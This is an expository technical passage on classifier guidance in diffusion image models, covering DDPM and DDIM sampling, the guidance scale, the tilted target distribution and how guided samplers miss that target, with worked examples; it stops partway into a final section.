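# Classifier guidance in diffusion models: why average classifier scores rise while some samples get worse

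## Background: diffusion sampling, classifiers and what "quality" can mean

Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model, a widely used kind of image generator, towards pictures of a chosen class. While the picture is still forming, a second network (the classifier) estimates how probable the chosen class is, and the sampler shifts the picture in the direction that raises this probability. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, gave the technique its name and its usual form. On average it makes pictures easier to recognise as their class, but some come out worse than they would have without it. Understanding how both can happen requires knowing what the sampler does at each step and what people mean when they call one picture better than another.

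### Adding noise and removing it

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced the basic idea of diffusion models, which is to slowly destroy the structure in data by a fixed procedure and train a model to restore it. Much later work builds on the version in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM) (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

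Take a training picture $x_0$, which to the computer is a long list of pixel values. The forward process mixes it with Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) over $T$ small steps. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so one can jump straight to any step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$. At the last step, their schedule leaves about 0.6% of the original picture's amplitude, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise.

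To train the model, we pick a picture, a random step $t$ and some random noise, combine them into $x_t$, and have a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ predict the noise. The loss is the squared error. The network can't predict the noise exactly, because many clean pictures could have produced the same $x_t$, each with different noise. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the noise over all these possibilities, weighted by how likely each is given $x_t$.

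That average turns out to carry exactly the information needed to run the process backwards. Write $p_t(x)$ for the probability density of noised pictures at step $t$. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$: the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises the log-density fastest. For a single bell curve with centre $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ the score is $(m - x)/\sigma^2$, which points at the centre and grows with distance from it. The noise prediction and the score differ only by a factor:

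$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

So subtracting predicted noise amounts to moving towards regions where noised data are denser.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, wrote the same thing in continuous time. If the forward process is $dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$, with $dw$ an increment of random noise, then a result that Anderson proved in 1982 gives the reverse:

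$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]dt + g(t)\,d\bar w.$$

The designer chooses $f$ and $g$, so the score is the only unknown. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that once the score has been learned, integrating this equation numerically from noise back to data generates a picture.

### Random and deterministic samplers

A DDPM sampler starts from pure noise and repeats the following step until it reaches $x_0$:

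$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \;-\; \frac{(1-\alpha_t)\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}} \;+\; \sigma_t z,$$

where $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and puts a little new noise back. Two runs from the same starting point therefore drift apart and end in different pictures.

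Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also supports a sampler with no fresh noise at all, known as DDIM. It first works out the clean picture that the current noise prediction implies,

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

and then adds the predicted noise back at the next lower level: $x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. Both samplers are settings of one formula with an adjustable amount of fresh noise, and DDIM is the setting at zero. The motive was speed. By their estimate, generating 50,000 tiny pictures (32 by 32 pixels) with DDPM took around 20 hours on a single graphics card, and DDIM can skip most of the steps, which made it 10 to 50 times faster.

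In continuous time, a deterministic equation has the same relation to the random one. It keeps $f$ and half of the score term and drops the noise, and Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues showed that it produces the same density of pictures at every noise level. With exact scores and fine enough steps, a random and a deterministic sampler therefore produce the same distribution, though the individual pictures differ. Under DDIM the starting noise fixes the result, so an experimenter can see what guidance did to a particular sample by running the sampler with and without guidance from the same starting noise and comparing the two pictures. Under DDPM the experimenter also has to reuse every noise draw along the way.

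### Where the classifier comes in

The sampling method described so far generates pictures of anything in the training data. To generate only pictures of a class $y$, say spaniels, the sampler needs the score of the noised spaniel pictures, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t \mid y)$. One can train a network to estimate this score directly by giving it the label as an extra input. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, remark that this approach often gives disappointing pictures, for reasons that nobody fully understands.

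Bayes' rule offers another route. For a noised picture $x_t$,

$$p_t(x_t \mid y) = \frac{p_t(x_t)\,p_t(y \mid x_t)}{p(y)}.$$

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to $x_t$. The class frequency $p(y)$ does not depend on the picture, so its gradient is zero, and what remains is

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(y \mid x_t).$$

The conditional score is the unconditional score plus the gradient of the log class probability. A diffusion model trained without labels supplies the first term, and a classifier supplies the second.

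A one-dimensional example shows how much the unconditional score and the classifier each contribute to the conditional score. Suppose that at some noise level two equally common classes have normal distributions centred at $+1$ and $-1$, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $p$ be the probability of the $+1$ class at a point $x$. The unconditional score is $(2p - 1 - x)/\sigma^2$ and the classifier's term is $2(1-p)/\sigma^2$. Their sum is $(1-x)/\sigma^2$, the score of the $+1$ distribution alone. At the midpoint $x = 0$, the unconditional score is zero, so the whole sum comes from the classifier's term. Well inside the $+1$ class, $p$ is close to 1 and the classifier's term is close to zero.

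Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, question whether the decomposition holds in practice. They doubt that the noise added at each step is generally independent of the class, as the derivation in Dhariwal and Nichol assumes. On one-dimensional data much like the example above, they trained a label-conditioned model and, separately, an unlabelled model plus a classifier. When they ran both from the same starting noises, the paths differed. This gap more likely comes from imperfectly trained networks and finite steps than from a failure of the assumption, because the standard forward process adds noise independently of the label, which makes the assumption true by construction.

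### Why the classifier has to read noise

The classifier's term in the sum is $p_t(y \mid x_t)$, the probability of the class given a noised picture, and it is a different function at every noise level. A classifier trained on clean photographs doesn't supply it, because the picture is mostly noise for most of the sampling run and training on clean photographs does nothing to ensure a sensible gradient there. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, count this among the method's practical drawbacks, since it rules out using a standard pre-trained classifier.

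A suitable classifier is not hard to train. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took labelled pictures, added a random amount of noise to each, and trained a classifier that also receives the noise level as input. They used the standard cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label). Dhariwal and Nichol did much the same on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the same noise as their diffusion model, built the classifier from the downsampling half of that model's architecture, and added random crops to reduce overfitting.

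Guidance can also use a classifier trained only on clean images. *GUIDE* (2024), a method for training classifiers on a sequence of tasks, estimates the clean image $\hat x_0$ from the noised image $x_t$ and applies such a classifier to the estimate. This is an approximation. The correct class probability for a noised image is the average of the class probabilities of all the clean images that could have produced it, whereas GUIDE classifies a single average of those images. The two results can differ considerably early in sampling, when the averaged image is blurry.

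### Why anyone wanted this in 2021

In early 2021, the strongest image generators on most benchmarks were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real data. A GAN's input is a random vector. Drawing that vector from a normal distribution with the tails cut off gives fewer unusual images and more convincing ones, so users can easily trade diversity (how much of the real variety the whole set covers) for fidelity (how convincing single samples are).

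Diffusion models covered more of the real variety than GANs, but their samples looked worse. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that part of the gap arose because diffusion models lacked a control for trading variety for image quality. The obvious ways to add one, scaling the model's score or reducing the noise in the reverse process, produce blurry pictures. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already used a classifier's gradient to guide the generation of small pictures by class. Dhariwal and Nichol multiplied this gradient by an adjustable factor, the guidance scale, and treated that factor as the missing control.

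Classifier-free guidance has since become the usual method. Ho and Salimans replaced the classifier's gradient with the difference between a conditional and an unconditional score, both from one network that sometimes trains with the label blanked out. Results about either method often carry over to the other because, by Bayes' rule, this difference equals the classifier gradient when both scores are exact. Learned scores are not exact, and their difference need not be the gradient of any classifier. Still, in small experiments, Zhao and Schwing saw sampling paths bend away from the boundary between classes under both methods.

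### Three things called quality

"Guidance improves quality" can refer to at least three quantities, and much of the confusion about guidance comes from sliding between them.

The true class probability $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ given picture $x$ under the real joint distribution of pictures and labels. If $y$ is "spaniel", it is the fraction of pictures exactly like $x$ that are labelled "spaniel". Mathematical results about guidance usually concern this probability, but nobody can compute it for photographs. The guiding classifier's output is a trained network's estimate of it, and the sampler follows the gradient of this estimate because the true probability is unavailable. A judge's verdict is an assessment of the finished picture by a person, another classifier or a statistical score.

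Suppose a sampler produces a picture with a spaniel's coat and ears but a badly malformed head. A person would reject the picture at a glance, but the guiding classifier gives "spaniel" a probability of 0.99 because the coat and ears are enough to separate spaniels from its other classes. The true class probability may also be high, since it depends on how common such a picture is among spaniels relative to everything else, not on how common it is overall. If the malformed head makes the picture a million times rarer than an ordinary spaniel photograph, but the picture is rarer still among pictures of anything else, the true class probability stays near 1. If the head is so deformed that a picture like it would more often show a plush toy than a dog, the true class probability drops, but a classifier that relies on ears and coat may still return 0.99.

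An image can also look good without having a high class probability. For example, a sharp, well-composed photograph of a dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds has a true probability of about one half for each breed, though viewers would find nothing wrong with it.

In their first experiments, Dhariwal and Nichol set the guidance scale to 1, the value in the Bayes formula. Their classifier assigned the intended classes a probability of around 50% on the finished samples, but the images did not match those classes when Dhariwal and Nichol looked at them.

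### Scores for sets of pictures

Since people are slow and expensive judges, researchers mostly report automatic scores. Four recur in the literature on guidance.

Inception Score evaluates generated pictures using a standard image classifier, the Inception network. The score is high when the classifier assigns each picture to one class with high probability and the pictures together cover many classes.

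The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far apart the distributions of Inception network features are for generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better, and poor fidelity and poor diversity both raise it.

Precision measures fidelity as the fraction of generated pictures that fall inside the region of feature space that real pictures occupy. Recall measures diversity as the fraction of real pictures that fall inside the region that generated pictures occupy.

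Dhariwal and Nichol, who used all four metrics, call them an imperfect proxy for human judgement. They note, for example, that a model that memorised a small part of its training data would still get a high Inception Score. Inception Score and FID both rely on an image classifier, so Ho and Salimans worry that a method that follows classifier gradients might improve these scores by exploiting classifiers, without making better pictures.

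All four metrics describe sets of samples. Ho and Salimans, for example, computed each Inception Score and FID from 50,000 samples. If guidance moves 1,000 of 50,000 pictures into the realistic region and pushes 500 others out of it, precision rises by 0.01, the same as if 500 had moved in and none had left.

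## One guided sampling step and the target it aims at

Guidance changes a set of pictures only by changing the sampling steps that produce each one. Dhariwal and Nichol start from the ordinary random sampler. At each step, the diffusion model proposes a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the sampler draws the next picture $x_{t-1}$ from it. The covariance is diagonal, so each pixel value has its own variance and independent noise.

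A guided sampler also runs the classifier on the current picture $x_t$ and computes the gradient

$$g = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid x_t),$$

where $p_\phi$ is the guiding classifier's estimate and $y$ the wanted class. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the log class probability rises as that value rises. The sampler then draws the next picture from a shifted Gaussian:

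$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N(\mu + s\,\Sigma g,\ \Sigma).$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 0$, the sampler is unguided. Any other value shifts the mean of each step but doesn't change the amount of fresh noise.

If a pixel value has a variance of 0.01 in this step and the gradient there is 3, then at $s = 1$ the mean moves by 0.03, which is small next to the added noise, whose standard deviation is 0.1. Such shifts still matter because they can add up over the sampler's hundreds of steps, while the noise partly cancels. At $s = 10$ the mean moves by 0.3 in one step, which is three standard deviations of the noise.

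Guidance doesn't require retraining the diffusion model. The extra computation is one forward and one backward pass through the classifier at every step, and the classifier is fairly small. For 256 by 256 pixel images, Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier with 54 million parameters and a diffusion model with 554 million.

### Where the shift comes from

The factor $\Sigma g$ comes from an approximation to the exact conditional step. To generate pictures of class $y$, the sampler should draw $x_{t-1}$ from $p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y)$. By Bayes' rule,

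$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y) = \frac{p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; p(y \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)}{p(y \mid x_t)}.$$

Because the noise is independent of the label, $x_t$ adds no information about the class once we know $x_{t-1}$, so $p(y \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$ equals $p(y \mid x_{t-1})$. The denominator is constant with respect to $x_{t-1}$. The exact conditional step is therefore the model's own proposal multiplied by the class probability $p(y \mid x_{t-1})$ and renormalised.

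Strictly, the starting noise $x_T$ should also depend on the class. Dhariwal and Nichol ignore this because after enough noising $x_T$ is nearly Gaussian for every class.

Nobody can sample from the product directly, since normalising it would require the classifier's output on every possible next picture. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that a shifted Gaussian approximates it. The derivation replaces the log class probability near $\mu$ with a straight line (a first-order Taylor expansion):

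$$\log p_\phi(y \mid x) \approx \log p_\phi(y \mid \mu) + (x-\mu)^\top g.$$

The log-density of the Gaussian proposal is $-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ plus a constant. Add the two and complete the square:

$$-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + (x-\mu)^\top g = -\tfrac12 (x-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g) + \tfrac12\, g^\top \Sigma g.$$

The last term does not depend on $x$. The other terms give the log-density of a Gaussian with mean $\mu + \Sigma g$ and unchanged covariance $\Sigma$. Replacing $g$ with $sg$ changes the mean to $\mu + s\Sigma g$.

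The straight line has to be accurate only over the range of pictures that the Gaussian is likely to produce. Dhariwal and Nichol express this by assuming that $\log p_\phi(y \mid x)$ has low curvature compared with $\Sigma^{-1}$, which they justify by the limit of infinitely many steps, where $\Sigma$ shrinks to zero. Real samplers take a few hundred steps or fewer. A large scale $s$ also makes the assumption harder to satisfy, because multiplying the log-probability by $s$ multiplies its curvature by $s$.

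The derivation takes the gradient at $\mu$, the expected next picture, whereas the published algorithm takes it at the current picture $x_t$. The difference hardly matters when the steps are small, because the two points are close together, but it is another source of error when sampling uses few steps.

### The deterministic sampler

This derivation does not carry over to DDIM, which adds no fresh noise and so has no Gaussian to shift. For DDIM, Dhariwal and Nichol go back to the sum of scores. Since the noise prediction is a negative multiple of the score, adding the classifier's gradient to the score means subtracting a multiple of it from the predicted noise:

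$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; g.$$

The sampler takes the usual DDIM step with $\hat\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta$. (The printed algorithm lists $s$ among its inputs but leaves it out of the formula for $\hat\epsilon$, which looks like a slip.) This moves the estimate of the clean picture by $s\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ times $g$. In effect, the sampler keeps some of what it would otherwise have removed as noise, namely whatever raises the class probability.

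The two versions give nearly the same result when steps are small. Using $\hat\epsilon$ in the DDPM formula for the mean shifts the mean by $s\,g\,(1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. In a common version of DDPM, the variance of each step is $1-\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_t$ is close to 1, so this shift is almost exactly $s\Sigma g$.

### Why they raised the scale above 1

If the diffusion model and the classifier were both exact, a scale of 1 would be the right choice because the sampler would produce the real distribution of spaniel pictures. In practice, the samples at scale 1 didn't look like their classes. The classifier gave the intended classes a probability of about 50%, which is far above chance for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but low for pictures that are supposed to be typical of their class.

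Dhariwal and Nichol fixed this by raising the scale. The classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100% and the pictures began to match their classes. They illustrate this with an unconditional model guided towards "Pembroke Welsh corgi". At scale 1 the samples are not convincing corgis, and at scale 10 they are far more consistent with the class.

They don't explain why scale 1 fell short. Since exact networks would not have this problem, the cause must lie in the learned networks or in the finite steps. The classifier may have had accurate probabilities but a poor gradient. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) constructs classifiers whose probabilities converge to the true ones while their gradients stay wrong, but it is unknown whether this happened in 2021.

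What they do explain is what scaling means. Multiplying a gradient by $s$ gives the gradient of a power:

$$s\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)^s.$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 increases the ratio between them. If the classifier gives two pictures probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first has 1.8 times the weight of the second at $s = 1$, and $(0.9/0.5)^{10}$, or about 357, times the weight at $s = 10$. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore expected a larger scale to concentrate the samples on pictures to which the classifier gives high probabilities, making the samples more convincing but less varied.

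Multiplying the base density by this power and renormalising gives the tilted distribution:

$$p_s(x) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s}{Z_s}, \qquad Z_s = \int p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s\,dx.$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is 0, the target is the base model's distribution. At $s = 1$, it is the exact class-conditional distribution, $p(x \mid y)$. At any scale above 1, the target differs from the distribution of real images in the class.

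The scale means something different when the base model already takes the label as input. Ho and Salimans write $w$ for the weight in that case and point out that

$$p(x \mid y)\,p(y \mid x)^w \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^{1+w}.$$

Guiding a conditional model with weight $w$ thus has the same target as guiding an unconditional model with scale $1 + w$. The corgis at scale 10 correspond to $w = 9$. With learned networks, the two methods do not work equally well, and Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by guiding a conditional model.

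For those conditional models, the best scales tried with 250 random steps were 0.5 for pictures 128 pixels wide, 1 for 256 pixels and 4 for 512 pixels. With only 25 DDIM steps, they were 1.25, 2.5 and 9, all more than twice as large. If the samplers reached the tilted distribution, the choice of sampler would not affect the best scale. So in practice people tune $s$ for each system, and the same value can give stronger or weaker guidance in different systems.

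### What the tilted distribution maximises

The tilted distribution solves an optimisation problem over whole distributions, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Guidance is therefore not a search for the single picture with the highest class probability.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution $q$ and the base $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx.$$

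The divergence is the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over samples $x$ drawn from $q$. For example, if $q$ is the base distribution $p$ restricted to a region that holds one in every thousand base samples, $q$ is a thousand times denser than $p$ everywhere in that region, so the divergence is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. If $q$ produces things the base never produces, the divergence is infinite.

The divergence is never negative. The logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $q$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $p/q$, which is at most $\log 1 = 0$. Hence $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \le 0$, with equality only when $q$ and $p$ are the same distribution.

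Now score every possible distribution $q$ by

$$J(q) = s\,\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The claim is that $p_s$ has the highest score. To prove it, write out the divergence of $q$ from $p_s$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_s) = \int q(x) \log \frac{q(x)\,Z_s}{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s}\,dx = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - s\,\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \log Z_s.$$

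Rearranged, this is

$$J(q) = \log Z_s - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_s).$$

The first term is the same for every $q$. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at $q = p_s$.

Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the result for any reward function and obtains class conditioning by taking $\log p(y \mid x)$ as the reward. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025) starts from the same objective and credits its solution to Ziebart and colleagues (2008). Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, explain that without the penalty, the best distribution would collapse onto the few outputs with the highest reward and discard what the base model had learned.

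The scale $s$ sets the trade-off between the two terms: a gain of 1 in the expected log class probability offsets an increase of up to $s$ in the divergence. No distribution has a higher expected log class probability than $p_s$ without also diverging more from the base. If one did, its score $J$ would be higher than that of $p_s$, which the proof rules out.

A single guided step solves a small version of the same problem. Suppose we may move the mean of the proposal by some amount $\delta$. To first order, the log class probability rises by $g^\top\delta$. By a formula in Lu's notes, two Gaussians with the same covariance $\Sigma$ whose means differ by $\delta$ have a divergence of $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. So the best move maximises

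$$s\,g^\top\delta - \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta = s\Sigma g$, exactly the shift in the algorithm.

For the earlier pixel value, with variance 0.01 and gradient 3, the gain in log class probability is 0.09 at $s = 1$ and the divergence is 0.045. At $s = 10$, the gain is ten times as large, at 0.9, and the divergence is a hundred times as large, at 4.5.

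### A worked example

All of this can be computed exactly in one dimension. Let the base distribution be the standard normal $\mathcal N(0, 1)$, and let the class probability at $x$ be

$$p(y \mid x) = e^{-(x-2)^2/2}.$$

It equals 1 at $x = 2$ and falls off on both sides. At $x = 0$, where base samples are densest, it is about 0.14. Multiplying the base density by the class probability to the power $s$ gives

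$$p_s(x) \propto e^{-x^2/2 \,-\, s(x-2)^2/2},$$

which is a normal distribution with mean $2s/(1+s)$ and variance $1/(1+s)$. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the expected log class probability is $-\tfrac12\,[v + (m-2)^2]$ and the divergence from the base is $\tfrac12\,(v + m^2 - 1 - \log v)$.

| Scale $s$ | Mean | Variance | Expected log class probability | KL from the base |
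|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.18 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 2.40 |

Most of the gain in expected log class probability comes from the first unit of scale. Going from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$ raises it by 1.75 and adds 0.60 to the divergence, or about 0.34 per unit gained. This ratio is 1.9 from $s = 1$ to $s = 4$, and 6 from $s = 4$ to $s = 10$. It rises because the optimum at scale $s$ already includes every improvement that adds less than $s$ to the divergence per unit gained, so any further improvement must add at least that much. Beyond $s = 10$ there is almost nothing left to gain, because the log class probability cannot exceed zero. Raising $s$ from 10 to 100 would add another 1.38 to the divergence for a gain of less than 0.06.

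The distribution also narrows as $s$ increases. About 95% of base samples lie between −1.96 and 1.96. At $s = 10$ the same share lies between 1.23 and 2.41, a range less than a third as wide. Part of the divergence from the base comes from the shift in the mean, and part comes from the narrowing, which is a loss of variety. The narrowing accounts for about a sixth of the increase in divergence from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$, and almost half of the increase from $s = 4$ to $s = 10$. Ho and Salimans computed a similar case numerically, with three classes in two dimensions. As they increased the guidance, each class moved away from the others and most of its samples ended up in a smaller region.

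The example also shows that the algorithm's formula overshoots when a step is too large for the straight-line approximation. If $\mathcal N(0,1)$ is the proposal for a single step, the gradient of the log class probability at its mean is 2, so the formula shifts the mean to $2s$ and leaves the variance at 1. At $s = 1$ it puts the mean at 2, but the correct mean is 1. At $s = 10$ it puts the mean at 20, where the class probability is $e^{-162}$, but the correct mean is 1.82. With a step variance of 0.01, the shift is too long by only 1% at $s = 1$ and 10% at $s = 10$.

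In this example the class probability varies smoothly, so the target keeps changing as $s$ grows. For photographs it may change much less. If a clean picture leaves no doubt about its class, $p(y \mid x)$ is close to 0 or 1, and raising it to the tenth power hardly changes it. The targets at scales 1 and 10 would then be nearly the same with exact class probabilities, yet the corgis looked very different. Errors in the networks probably account for some of that difference. But at scales other than 1, guided sampling misses its target, the tilted distribution, even with exact networks and tiny steps. As Lu shows, this is because the sampler applies the power to the class probability of noised pictures, which is not the same as applying it to clean pictures and then adding noise.

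## The distribution that guided sampling produces

To draw from the tilted distribution exactly, a sampler needs its score at every noise level. Take clean pictures with density $p(x_0)\,p(y \mid x_0)^s/Z_s$ and add noise up to step $t$. The density of the result is

$$p_{s,t}(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z_s}\int p(x_0)\,p(y \mid x_0)^s\,p(x_t \mid x_0)\,dx_0 = \frac{p_t(x_t)}{Z_s}\;\mathbb E\big[\,p(y \mid x_0)^s \,\big|\, x_t\big].$$

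The second equality uses Bayes' rule to rewrite $p(x_0)\,p(x_t \mid x_0)$ as $p_t(x_t)\,p(x_0 \mid x_t)$. So the exact method adds $\nabla \log \mathbb E[p(y \mid x_0)^s \mid x_t]$ to the base score.

Guidance adds $s\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$ to the model's score. The class probability of a noisy picture $x_t$ is the average of $p(y \mid x_0)$ over the clean pictures $x_0$ that could have produced it, so this term equals $s\,\nabla \log \mathbb E[p(y \mid x_0) \mid x_t]$. The exact method instead adds $\nabla \log \mathbb E[p(y \mid x_0)^s \mid x_t]$, which raises each probability to the power $s$ before averaging. The two terms agree at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, but generally not at other scales.

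Suppose a noised picture could have come from either of two clean pictures with equal probability, one with class probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. At $s = 4$, raising each class probability to the fourth power and then averaging gives $(0.6561 + 0.0001)/2 \approx 0.328$, while averaging first and then raising to the fourth power gives $0.5^4 = 0.0625$.

The sampler follows gradients, so its path depends on how these quantities change as the noisy picture changes. Let $q$ be the probability that the noisy picture came from the better clean picture. As $q$ goes from 0 to 1, $\log \mathbb E[p^4]$ and $4\log \mathbb E[p]$ both rise by 8.79. But between $q = 0.5$ and $q = 1$, the exact quantity, $\log \mathbb E[p^4]$, rises by only 0.69, while $4\log \mathbb E[p]$, which guidance uses, rises by 2.35. At $q = 0.5$, guidance pushes 3.2 times as hard as the exact method, and it keeps pushing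 harder when the sample is already likely to end up at the better picture.

### How far the samplers miss

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) works out an example in which every distribution has a formula. The label $c$ is drawn from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, the data point $x$ is $c$ plus another draw from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, and the target class is $c = 0$. The base distribution has variance 2 and the class has variance 1, both centred at zero. At scale $s$, the tilted distribution has variance $2/(s+1)$. The guided random sampler (DDPM) produces a normal distribution with variance $(2 - 2^{2-2s})/(2s-1)$, and the guided deterministic sampler (DDIM) produces one with variance $2^{1-s}$.

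| Scale $s$ | Tilted distribution | Guided DDPM | Guided DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

These variances assume exact scores and infinitely small steps, so their differences from the tilted variance come from the method. Both guided samplers produce too little variance, and DDIM produces far less than DDPM. (For large guidance scales, the paper puts the DDPM variance at about twice the tilted one, but its formulas give about half.) In DDIM, guidance shrinks $x$ by an extra factor at every step, and these factors multiply. DDPM adds fresh noise at each step, which partly offsets the shrinking.

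For the deterministic sampler, there is also a formula that covers general data. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived it by comparing how the guided density and the tilted density of noised pictures change over time. They write it with the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. In terms of the classifier's gradient, the guided density is, up to normalisation,

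$$\hat p_s(x) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s\, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\, s(s-1)\int_0^T g(t)^2\, \big\|\nabla \log p_t(y \mid X_t)\big\|^2 dt\right),$$

where $X_t$ is the sampling path that ends at $x$ and $g(t)$ is the noise strength from the forward process. (Strictly, the integral stops just short of $t = 0$, where scores can blow up.) The first two factors are the tilted distribution. For $s > 1$, the exponential lowers the density of pictures whose paths ran through regions where the classifier's gradient was large.

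In the example with normal distributions, the exponential is $\exp(-\tfrac12 x^2\,[2^{s-1} - (s+1)/2])$. Multiplying the tilted density by it gives a normal density with variance $2^{1-s}$, which matches the DDIM column.

Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle, with four neighbouring points twice as likely under the condition as the other six. They drew 200,000 samples per setting with a 50-step DDIM sampler. The share of samples at each point closely matched the prediction. At constant scales from 3 to 9, moving at most about 2% of the samples would have made the two agree exactly. The tilted distribution gives the four favoured points equal shares at every scale, but at scale 9 the least common of the four received only a tenth as many samples as the most common. The two favoured points next to the less likely points nearly vanished.

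The formula is exact, but the guided distribution is still hard to compute. Evaluating it at one picture requires retracing that picture's whole path, and the normalising constant is unknown.

### What the random sampler does at each step

Bradley and Nakkiran found that, in continuous time, one guided DDPM step equals an unguided DDIM step towards the class followed by a step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics repeatedly moves a sample a little way along a score and adds a matching amount of noise. If it runs long enough at a fixed noise level, its samples follow the distribution with that score.

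The proof is a line of algebra. Write $a$ for the conditional score and $b$ for the unconditional one. A guided DDPM step moves the sample in proportion to $s\,a + (1-s)\,b$. An unguided DDIM step accounts for $\tfrac12 a$ of this, and the remainder is

$$\left(s - \tfrac12\right)a + (1-s)\,b = \tfrac12\Big[(2s-1)\,a + (2-2s)\,b\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the guided score at scale $2s - 1$. At $s = 4$, the Langevin step therefore targets the distribution of noised images weighted by the seventh power of their class probability.

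The sampler takes only one Langevin step before the noise level changes, so it never gets close to that sharper distribution. In tests with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL, Bradley and Nakkiran found that guidance appeared stronger when they took more Langevin steps per noise level. They also found that 200 guided DDPM steps produced similar pictures to 100 DDIM steps, each paired with a Langevin step.

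The equivalence does not cover guided DDIM or explain why the two guided samplers often produce similar outputs in practice when they differ so much in theory. Bradley and Nakkiran ran one suggestive experiment, with three classes on a line and a guidance scale of 3. When they widened the classes to increase the overlap, the two samplers' outputs became more similar.

### Towards the far edge of the class

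The effect of the mismatch is clearest when the classes do not overlap, because the tilted distribution is then the class's own distribution at every guidance scale of 1 or more.

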